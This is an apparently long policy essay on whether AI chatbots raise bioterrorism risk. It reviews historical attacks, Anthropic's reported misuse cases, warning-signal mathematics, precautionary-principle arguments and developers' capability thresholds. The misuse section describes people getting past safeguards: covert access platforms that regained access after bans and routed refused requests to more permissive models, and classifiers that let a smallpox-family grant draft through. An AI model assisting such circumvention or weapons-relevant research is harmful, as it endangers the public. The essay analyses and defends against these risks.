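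People who plan attacks alone also tend to give themselves away. Righetti cites one study in which 26 percent of lone attackers revealed specific plans and another in which 76 percent leaked something. In a third study, an average of 1,900 days passed between an attacker's first preparations and arrest. That gives the police years to notice, but it also means they are often slow to do so.

Someone who plans an attack with a hosted chatbot leaves a written record on a company's servers. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* reports that researchers have documented at least five lone extremists, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland, who consulted chatbots before attacks. If such people turned to biology, the first to try would probably be clumsy. The police or the developer might catch them, and the developer could then tighten its safeguards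 before anyone more competent succeeded.

### What three earlier attacks warned of

In September 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, poisoned restaurant food in the nearby town of The Dalles. They wanted to keep their opponents from voting in a county election. The attack made 751 people ill but killed none. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* describes two waves of illness. The first affected at least 88 people, and the second, which started the day after the first ended, affected at least 586.

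The first wave of illness had the same cause as the second, and it was visible because patients were going to their doctors. But health officials blamed restaurant workers' hygiene, and investigators took about a year to establish that the poisoning was deliberate. The group had meant the whole outbreak as a rehearsal for an election-day attack, which it then abandoned. If the attack had gone ahead that November, officials would not yet have recognised the poisoning of 751 people as a warning.

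Aum Shinrikyo's attempt in Tokyo attracted even more attention at the time. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records that five residents complained about a smell on 29 June. There were 41 complaints the next day and 118 the day after. Officials traced the smell to the cult's headquarters and asked to inspect the building, but members refused. They took air samples and found no apparent risk to health. Police already suspected the cult of kidnapping but lacked strong evidence. They learned what had caused the smell only after the subway attack in 1995.

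The cult tried several more times with anthrax and failed, according to *Anthrax revisited*. It also had a chemical programme. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, describes how members in Matsumoto released sarin, a nerve agent, near a dormitory that housed three judges hearing a lawsuit. The subway attack in March 1995 killed 14 people. An analyst who judged Aum Shinrikyo by its biological failures might have concluded that it was incompetent and no great danger. Those failures were a better warning about the group than about biological weapons, because they had the same cause as the chemical attacks, a wealthy group's willingness to kill strangers.

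The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The attacker mailed them in two batches, and doctors diagnosed the first patient on 4 October, five days before the postmark on the second and deadlier batch. Health officials at first thought the infection might be natural. The FBI later concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. The letters were therefore mainly a warning about trained insiders, the people who least need an AI model's help. The attack also led the US government to spend billions of dollars more on biodefence in the following years.

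None of the three attacks used a disease that spreads easily from person to person. They are good evidence that some people are willing to use biological weapons and that outsiders can take a long time to recognise an attack, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone could start an epidemic.

The public record also leaves out an unknown number of plots. Local police in the United States do not have to report a foiled plot to the federal government and may choose not to publicise it. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they believed that more than ten people a year set out to use it, which would mean the public hears of about one case in thirty.

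### Accidents and natural epidemics

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that the true toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit a military cause until 1992.

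The accident was a strong sign that the Soviet Union was still developing biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them, though it had nothing to do with terrorists. American officials suspected this within a year but could not prove it. A precursor can therefore be large, visible and correctly understood by some observers, and still lead to little action if a government is determined to hide the cause.

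Natural epidemics give governments practice at responding. The bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks considers the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence against AI-assisted attacks. Epidemics could also draw attackers to biological weapons. COVID-19 showed how much harm a virus could do, but research that Righetti cites found no sign that it made these weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State. Lone attackers may have reacted differently.

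### The cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic described five cases of possible biological misuse in the threat report that also covered the hacktivist and the dating network. To its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists who hid their locations because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions.

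The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators found that the request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI developers, but the operator regained access within days. The platform later began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude helped to edit some of the results.

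In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models kept the researcher on two of its weakest ones, and Anthropic judges that these two gave mostly clerical help.

Anthropic's classifiers let through most of the work in the other three projects, because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential. In one project, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not stop it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mainly for medical purposes. The headline of an Associated Press story on WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*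 (2026), fits the first case much better than these three.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. The same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists may not know which their employer wants. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports, which could indicate a weapons project or ordinary secrecy about state-funded research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

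These cases are, if anything, precursors of state weapons programmes. The users had training, laboratories and institutional support, so the cases are weak evidence about what a novice with a grudge might do. The cases are still valuable to governments, which would otherwise have little chance of learning about such research so early.

### Whether a blocked request is a warning

AI developers also see requests from people with no laboratory. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into such requests in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of them concerned poisons. The company banned accounts but did not notify the police, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Not every request was blocked, and experts who reviewed the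 conversations found some of the answers extremely worrying.

A request of this kind comes before any attack, and the developer can observe it in time to act. But it is hard to tell whether the request has the same cause as an attack, since most people who ask about poisons are presumably curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. Righetti assumes that in a given year 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try to make a virus as a weapon, along with 0.03 in a million other science graduates and 0.01 in a million other people. Applied to all 220 million people in Righetti's three groups, these rates give roughly two or three people a year worldwide. That is probably too many, because Righetti applies the rates only to people who could succeed, and others have less reason to try. Even so, it is far fewer than the hundreds of people whose requests came to light in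 one summer.

One blocked request is very weak evidence of a plot. A user who returns for months with increasingly practical questions is more worrying, especially if the same person has also bought suspicious supplies or made threats. But usually nobody sees all of this evidence, because the AI developer sees the questions, a supplier sees the orders and the police hear about the threats.

American law does not generally require developers to report such requests. OpenAI reports a conversation when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, a test that suits a planned shooting better than a biological project that might take a year. Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων* reports that members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills to require reports about users who seek information on weapons of mass destruction. Without such a rule,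 a warning can stop at the company that receives it, as United Airlines' alert did in 1974. A user whom OpenAI bans can try Claude, Gemini or Grok, all of which have received similar requests.

### Noticing a failed attack and withdrawing the model

Stein-Perlman's argument is strongest for small attacks with poisons or toxins. If a poisoner used a chatbot, the police might well find the conversations, and the developer would learn that its safeguards had failed. For epidemics, the argument holds only if an attack fails first and somebody recognises it.

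Righetti's estimate that about 20 percent of releases would cause an epidemic seems encouraging here. If releases were independent, there would be an 80 percent chance of at least one failure before the first epidemic. But a failure that nobody notices is no help. Let *p* be the chance that a release causes an epidemic and *d* the chance that people recognise a failed one. Each release then ends as an epidemic, a recognised failure or an unrecognised failure. The last of these changes nothing, so the chance that an epidemic comes before any recognised failure is

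*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

The right value for *p* is probably higher than 20 percent. Righetti's estimate allows for a 60 percent chance that no known virus could be used to start an epidemic, in which case there would be nothing to warn about. If one could be, the other assumptions in the estimate imply that about 40 percent of releases would succeed.

| Share of failures recognised | Chance of no warning if *p* is 20% | Chance of no warning if *p* is 40% |
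|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 40% |
| Half | 33% | 57% |
| One in ten | 71% | 87% |

The attacks in Oregon and Tokyo were recognised slowly, which is a reason to look at the lower rows. Laboratories can now compare samples from different patients much faster than they could then. This has presumably raised the share, but nobody has measured it.

Stein-Perlman is right that developers can withdraw a hosted model. Newsit reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models until the company blocked ways around their safeguards. But users keep what they have already learned from a withdrawn model, and a group that has finished planning may no longer need it. The developer must also discover that its model was involved.

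None of this is possible with open weights, which is why Stein-Perlman limits the claim to hosted models. A warning about a hosted model may come too late if an open model of similar ability appears soon afterwards. In mid-2026, open models were four to seven months behind hosted ones at cyber tasks. Many specialised biology programs, which scientists use to design proteins and other molecules, are already open. Transformer points out that most of them have no guardrails and nobody can recall them once they are online. War on the Rocks adds that they took only a fraction of the resources used to build the leading chatbots, so restrictions on a few large companies would not cover them.

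Stein-Perlman also makes an exception for capabilities that not even one team should be able to misuse. OpenAI had suggested that the number of successful attempts to get round safeguards in past deployments could count as evidence that its safeguards worked. Stein-Perlman objected that this number is weak evidence of how safeguards would hold up against a sophisticated team, and that using it makes no sense for such capabilities. Anthropic argues for prevention because it believes some biological capabilities are of this kind, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. The dispute also concerns the models of early 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now replacing the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

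### Why attacks have been so rare

Sceptics think the debate pays too much attention to ability and too little to motive. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

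Even people who want to kill have reasons not to use biological weapons. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals who consider biological agents bad weapons because an attacker cannot aim them, time them or easily protect allies from them. Bombs and guns are cheaper and more predictable. Olvera adds that AI also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier, so it may not change which weapon an attacker prefers.

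The reply is that this reasoning applies to attackers with a limited goal. A separatist movement has people it wants to protect, but a doomsday cult may not, and an uncontrollable weapon might suit it. Righetti notes that people acting alone may also be more willing to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer allies to protect. Such people are very rare, but just one could start an epidemic.

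Sceptics also disagree about how much protection the practical barriers provide. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse a virus's genetic code. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, another biosecurity specialist, estimated 40 to 70 in universities. They disagreed about how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. Sharkey's estimate implies that thousands of people have had the ability for years without using it. If Montague's is closer, AI could greatly increase the number of capable people by helping with that one step, if AI can teach it.

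Some of the sceptical writing is now out of date. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) objected to headlines implying that chatbots had put sophisticated biological weapons within anyone's reach. The objection was fair at the time. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the research and found it immature and often speculative. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts how quickly the developers' own assessments changed. By April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching its High threshold. Anthropic says it could still rule out that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, would meaningfully help sophisticated users, but it can no longer rule this out for its newest models.

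The sceptics' criticism of the evidence still has force, because a model's test score is weak evidence about real attacks. The barriers are also falling for reasons other than chatbots. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century. Attacks have stayed rare over that time, which supports Manheim's view that motive matters more than these barriers. The support would be weaker if the barriers, though lower, were still too high for nearly everyone with the motive.

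### What the absence of an epidemic attack is evidence for

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. This could be because almost nobody has wanted to, or because some people wanted to but lacked the ability. The record alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A model that teaches laboratory skills adds little danger if the limit is motive, but if the limit is ability, it could enable a terrorist to start an epidemic.

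The best evidence on motive comes from people who already had the ability. If Righetti's figure of 89,000 such people worldwide has held for 25 years and none of them has attempted an attack, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.12 attempts a year for the whole group. In Righetti's scenario, AI multiplies the number of capable people by eleven, which would raise the upper bound to about 1.3 attempts a year if the newcomers were as willing as the others. Righetti thinks the newcomers would be less willing, and puts the chance of an attempt before AI at only about 1 percent a year. But that 1 percent estimate depends on judgement and on comparisons with other kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents.

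Failed attempts are evidence that ability has mattered too. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists and other violent groups or individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Overall, 45 percent succeeded, but only 26 of the 130 attempts to obtain biological agents did, or 20 percent. Such databases probably miss more failures than successes, so the real success rate may be lower. Few of these people wanted to start an epidemic, and many might have given up at a later stage, but at least a hundred attempts to obtain a biological weapon failed.

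## The argument from missing warnings to prevention

Nobody knows how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is, or whether a visible failure would come first. Anthropic treats the lack of early warning as a reason to concentrate on prevention. Its remark to that effect is the short form of a longer argument:

1. The first successful attack may be a catastrophe.
2. Nothing that people learn afterwards can repair it.
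3. Nobody can show that its probability is negligible.
4. Preventing it costs less than the expected loss.
5. Safeguards must therefore come before any incident, and on weaker evidence than other harms require.

The opening premise is easy to accept because of the word "may". Even if most releases of a contagious disease would fail, as Righetti estimates, a failed release could warn people only if they recognised it. But the premise is also true of a self-spreading attack on widely used software, so the case for singling out biology depends on the rest of the argument, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

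### What people could learn from a first attack

People have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this cannot work for dangers that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. After extinction, nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Bostrom concluded that people would have to foresee such dangers, act decisively to prevent them, and accept the moral and economic costs of doing so.

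Most pandemics fall far short of this class. Bostrom lists influenza, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS alongside car accidents and Chernobyl, as disasters that people survived and learned from. For humankind as a whole, even the worst of them were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom did allow that a genetically engineered disease might be an exception. It comes fifth in a list of ways the world could end suddenly, ranked roughly by probability, two places below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. (Bostrom offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion.)

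Bostrom's reasoning therefore applies to an attack on the scale of COVID-19 only in a weaker form. After such an attack, developers would restrict their models, police would know what to look for, and a second attempt would probably be harder. Because governments and companies would learn so much from the first attack, the premise holds only in the sense that nobody could undo the harm.

The value of preventing the first attack depends on whether people would survive it and respond well. If they would, prevention avoids roughly the harm of one attack, which is enormous but finite. If the attack would end human history, preventing it saves the whole future. Anthropic's separate category for novel weapons comes closer to what Bostrom had in mind, but Anthropic calls that threat model inherently uncertain.

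### The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

Some economists reached a similar preference for caution without assuming anything about extinction. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered an area of wilderness that its owners could develop now or later. Owners who wait can still build next year, but they can't get the wilderness back once they build. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, whenever people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) made a related argument about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

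A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces the same kind of choice. Suppose that publishing the weights, rather than hosting the model, would bring extra benefits of $1 billion in the first year and $4 billion after that. Suppose also a 20 percent chance that the published model would enable misuse costing $15 billion, all of it after the first year. On average, publishing now is worth $2 billion more than hosting (1 + 4 − 0.2 × 15), so the developer might go ahead.

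But waiting is better if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer gives up the first $1 billion, then publishes only if the model is safe, which is worth $3.2 billion on average (0.8 × 4). If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only $1 billion (4 − 0.2 × 15), and the developer should publish now rather than test. As the OECD explains in *Quasi-option value*, delay has no benefit if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

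Arrow and Fisher's reasoning only works if people learn something while they wait, but the argument from missing warnings starts from the claim that small incidents will not teach people what they need to know. The two are compatible if the knowledge comes from somewhere other than incidents, such as laboratory trials with novices or research on who has tried to get biological weapons. A developer that holds a model back and does none of this work cannot appeal to quasi-option value.

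Economists also disagree about how widely the result holds. It is secure when the choice is all-or-nothing or when benefits rise in a straight line. Several later papers suggested that it often fails when people can choose how much to do and benefits are not linear. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the conditions in those papers were stricter than necessary, and that the real exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. (Fisher was defending his own result.)

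The original result fits the decision to publish weights well, because publishing is close to all-or-nothing. The case for waiting is weaker when setting a classifier, because a developer can choose how strict to make it and change that later. However, nobody can take back what a user learned while the setting was loose.

### Whether "not negligible" is enough

Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to act on what they know at the time, and they could not then be sure. The example supports the idea that ignorance is no excuse for ignoring a danger. But the bomb's builders responded to their uncertainty by calculating the risk, and when they judged the chance small enough, they went ahead rather than calling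 off the test.

The premise that nobody can show the probability to be negligible is almost too easy to satisfy. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk of one in a thousand, so the historical record can't show that the risk of any new kind of catastrophe is negligible. The next premise is much harder to satisfy because it compares the cost of prevention with the expected loss. Nobody can calculate an expected loss from the statement that something might happen, and the argument includes no other basis for the number.

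One way to fill the gap is to make the best estimate available, as Righetti does. Verbal ratings are less useful. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low but with substantial uncertainty. It also concluded that its development and release of models pass a cost-benefit test for society. To check that conclusion, a reader would have to guess what probability "very low" stands for, and a tenfold difference in the guess could reverse the answer.

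The other way is to use a rule that needs no probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. His argument rests partly on the distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Under uncertainty, one candidate is the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

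Maximin is less helpful here than it looks. The worst outcome of lax safeguards is a deliberate pandemic, while the worst outcome of strict ones may be a natural pandemic that kills just as many people because a blocked model would have helped scientists find a vaccine in time. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the rule doesn't favour either policy. People also know something about the probabilities. Righetti's range is very wide, but it still excludes a great deal, and it seems unwise to ignore that information just to avoid an argument about numbers.

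Sunstein gives two further reasons for precaution. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians may put off precautions whose burdens are immediate and whose benefits come much later. Both are good reasons to suspect that governments do too little about rare disasters in general, but they provide no evidence about the size of this particular risk. Sunstein also criticizes broader precautionary principles, which often seem to give clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

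### What it is worth to remove the risk

Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would cost $10 trillion. The added expected loss is $10 billion a year. Safeguards that removed this risk completely would be worth having if they cost less than $10 billion a year, including the value of any legitimate work they prevented. The table shows the expected loss if the added probability is ten times lower or higher, and whether safeguards that cost $5 billion a year would be worth having in each case.

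| Added yearly chance | Value of removing it | Safeguards costing $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion a year | Cost five times what they save |
| 0.1% | $10 billion a year | Save twice what they cost |
| 1% | $100 billion a year | Save twenty times what they cost |

Two people who agree about everything except the probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a quiet decade would not settle the matter.

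Righetti's central estimates imply that a future AI with no new safeguards could add about 0.85 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic. If each epidemic cost $10 trillion, removing that added risk would be worth $85 billion a year. Righetti's average epidemic kills an eighth as many people as COVID-19 did, and if the cost shrank in proportion, the value would fall to about $11 billion a year. The 90 percent range around Righetti's estimate for this scenario is wide enough to include any row of the table.

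The calculation also assumes that the safeguards work everywhere. If they stop only half of the attacks, they are worth half as much. Attackers can also choose among models, which is a bigger problem. If five companies offer equally capable models and attackers use whichever is least protected, the first four companies to add safeguards would pay for them and prevent almost nothing, while the fifth would prevent the whole $10 billion loss. This is why Anthropic assesses both the risk that its own models add and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

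Bostrom describes reducing existential risks as a global public good, which markets may undersupply because everybody benefits whether or not they pay. The same is true of preventing a pandemic. The argument therefore supports a rule that binds every developer better than it supports an appeal to one company's conscience. Each company also has a reason to wait for the others to act. Foresight alone may not overcome that incentive, since Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

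*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the fourth premise in a proposal for choosing capability thresholds. In principle, the reduction in expected damage from the safeguards that a threshold triggers should outweigh their drawbacks, including delays to useful applications. Karnofsky calls this a high bar and says that, to meet it, a threat should have a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. Karnofsky gives no probabilities for "substantial" and "nontrivial", and expects judgement calls to play a large role however much research people do.

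The same arithmetic explains why weaker evidence might be enough. A safeguard that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worth having if the probability of the loss is above *C*/*L*. For $5 billion of safeguards against a $10 trillion loss, that threshold is 0.05 percent. For a bank considering spending $5 million to prevent a $10 million fraud, it is 50 percent. Evidence can be weaker in the sense that a lower probability justifies action, but people still need to be just as careful in estimating that probability.

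Banks also have the advantage of being able to wait. Karnofsky uses fraud as an example of a threat that may not need a threshold, since early incidents could lead banks to invest in better detection, using the same kind of AI, before the damage became too great. He sees no need for an elaborate commitment in any domain when measures are cheap and quick, because a developer can adopt them as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible.

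### Resilience instead of restriction

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies put too much faith in preventing the dangers they can foresee. *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to recover from them. Anticipation works well when people know both what is coming and what to do about it. Otherwise it uses up resources on dangers that never arrive and leaves less for the ones nobody predicted. Wildavsky also objected to demanding proof of safety before anyone may try something new, because people discover many safer methods through trial and error.

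Trial and error needs errors that are small enough to survive and frequent enough to study, and a first-event domain may lack them. This objection to Wildavsky seems right about the first attack, but much of his case still holds. A safeguard on a model can stop only the attacks that use that model, whereas spare hospital capacity, fast tests and vaccine factories help protect a country against every epidemic, including natural ones.

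Suppose a natural pandemic that costs $10 trillion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and AI adds a 0.1 percent chance of a deliberate one. Preparations that reduce the damage from any pandemic by a tenth would save an average of $11 billion a year, slightly more than the $10 billion that perfect safeguards on AI models would save. But a government can do both, and the safeguards would still save $9 billion a year once the preparations were in place. It would have to choose between them only if it lacked the money or political attention for both.

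The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They prefer resilience to what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate the technology in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They also consider the model a poor place to stop misuse because it lacks context. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to the targets of a scam. They would rather rely on later defences, such as email filters.

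This argument is largely convincing for fraud. In the dating network that Anthropic found, no single conversation revealed the deception. Requests are also hard to judge without context in biology, since the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. But email filters improved because people had sent billions of unwanted emails, and nobody has had comparable practice in defending against a deliberate epidemic. Slow adoption also offers little protection, because an attack needs only one early adopter with bad intentions, even if a hospital system may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI.

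Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that restrictions do not last. Open models trail closed ones by roughly six months at cyber tasks. If the gap in biology is similar, safeguards on a new ability prevent only about half a year of added risk, worth $5 billion in the example above, before the ability is available without them. The safeguards may be worth more if people use that time to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. A developer that justifies restrictions as a way to gain time should therefore be able to say who is using the time and what they are building.

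### People harmed by precaution

Safeguards can also cause deaths by delaying medical treatments. If AI-assisted research would produce a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, and safeguards delay it by a month, about 8,300 more people die. Suppose the same safeguards prevent an added 0.1 percent yearly chance of an attack. If the attack would kill 20 million people, the safeguards prevent an expected 20,000 deaths a year and are still worth having. With 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's average, they prevent an expected 2,500 a year, which is fewer than the month's delay causes.

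These deaths are as irreversible as any an attacker causes, so Arrow and Fisher's reasoning doesn't automatically favour restriction. They are also much harder to see, because someone who dies of a disease in March doesn't know that a treatment would otherwise have been ready in February. After an attack, the public would want to know why the developer had released the model. A company worried about its reputation might therefore be too cautious, which is the opposite of the bias Sunstein expects from politicians.

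Defenders of safeguards can reply that most medical research doesn't involve the material that biological classifiers block, and that vetted scientists can get trusted access. If so, safeguards would rarely delay an important treatment by a month. Developers can measure how often they block legitimate work, so this part of the dispute is easier to settle than the probability of an attack. It is less clear how much medical progress would reduce the danger. Bostrom expected genetic medicine to bring better cures and vaccines, but saw no guarantee that defence would always keep pace with offence.

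### Tiny probabilities of enormous harms

For a harm the size of COVID-19, this reasoning does not justify spending much to remove a tiny risk. Removing a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of losing $10 trillion is worth only $10,000 a year, which would not pay for one employee. Critics' worry that such reasoning could justify anything applies when people are free to imagine a harm large enough to outweigh any probability, however small.

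The objection becomes serious when the possible loss has no upper limit. Bostrom notes that the harm of extinction is multiplied if the welfare of future generations counts. Someone who values the future at a billion times $10 trillion should be willing to pay $10 trillion a year, close to a tenth of world output, to remove a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of losing it. But someone else could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that the restricted research would have saved humanity. There is no evidence about which probability is larger, so the same calculation can be used to justify either restricting the research or allowing it.

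One defence is to consider only threats with a causal path that people can describe and test, which is the approach behind both OpenAI's plausibility criterion and Karnofsky's demand for a plausible threat model. This excludes made-up dangers but still admits detailed stories about extremely unlikely events, and detail can make a story seem more probable than it is. The best protection against being talked into anything is probably to keep the stakes at the level of a pandemic and leave extinction out of the calculation.

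The danger is political as well as mathematical. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, lists as an unanswered question how the field can keep the catastrophes it studies from becoming an excuse for dangerous actions. As a precedent, the American government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by the danger that Iraq had biological weapons and might pass them to terrorists. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, and the war killed well over a hundred thousand people.

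A chatbot's refusal is a far milder precaution than an invasion, and a developer can reverse it in an afternoon. Given the precedent, it is sensible to require better evidence for more drastic precautions. A probability high enough to justify a classifier may be far too low to justify reading everyone's private messages or banning a branch of research. The break-even calculation leads to the same conclusion, provided it counts lost liberty and the chance of being wrong against the precaution.

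### Frequent harms with a larger total

A developer that concentrates on rare catastrophes may neglect common harms that add up to more. Anterola and colleagues put the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at about $500 billion a year. If AI increased that cost by only 2 percent, the added harm would be $10 billion a year, the same as in the biological example, but the victims could be identified without waiting for a catastrophe. An increase of 10 percent would add $50 billion a year.

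The usual reply is that the total matters less than what one more safeguard would achieve. Banks, insurers and police already have strong reasons to fight fraud because they see the losses every month. Few organisations have a similar reason to pay to prevent something that has never happened, so a developer's effort may make more difference in preventing it. This is plausible, but it assumes that banks, insurers and police are coping with fraud. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a quarter in 2025, even though banks and police had seen many similar frauds before.

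A harm that falls below a threshold is not necessarily small, either. Karnofsky's figures of $10 billion and $100 billion are for catastrophes, and the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 are far below both. The victims still have a claim on developers' attention, whether or not anyone attempts a biological attack.

A certain loss of $10 billion every year has the same expected harm as a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing $10 trillion. One reason to count the second as worse is that insurers can cover $10 billion a year out of premiums, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion at once. Another is that hospitals that can treat a steady flow of patients would turn people away in a pandemic. A reason to give the first more weight is that its victims will certainly exist.

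## What capability thresholds can rest on in each domain

Banks and police can count frauds and respond to what they find. An AI developer that wants to act before any incident needs another signal, and most use the model's abilities. A capability threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. For cyberattacks, testers can have a model attack a simulated company network and see whether it can take control of it. Nobody can test a model by having it help with a real biological weapon, so developers rely on exams, trials with harmless stand-ins and expert opinion.

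### The wording at three companies

The table paraphrases the thresholds of three leading developers. Anterola and colleagues collected OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording, and Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Developer | Cyberattacks | Known biological or chemical weapons | More advanced weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the technical work without human help |
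| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Substitutes for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |

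OpenAI is writing a replacement for its framework, but it was still applying the Critical cyber threshold in September 2026.

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describe what would happen in the world as a result. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold requires estimating how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. Crime statistics help with this for cyberattacks, but there is almost nothing to base an estimate on for biological weapons.

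OpenAI says High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. This distinction resembles the one between graded and first-event domains, except that OpenAI applies it within each field. Past incidents are a reasonable guide to the risk from a model that lets criminals carry out more of the usual attacks, but a poor guide if the model can devise new ones.

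The developers also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares novices using the model with novices using the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed starting point matters because it captures small gains that add up across releases. If each of six successive models is 20 percent more helpful than the last, no single release looks alarming, but the sixth is about three times as helpful as the original tools (1.2^6 ≈ 3).

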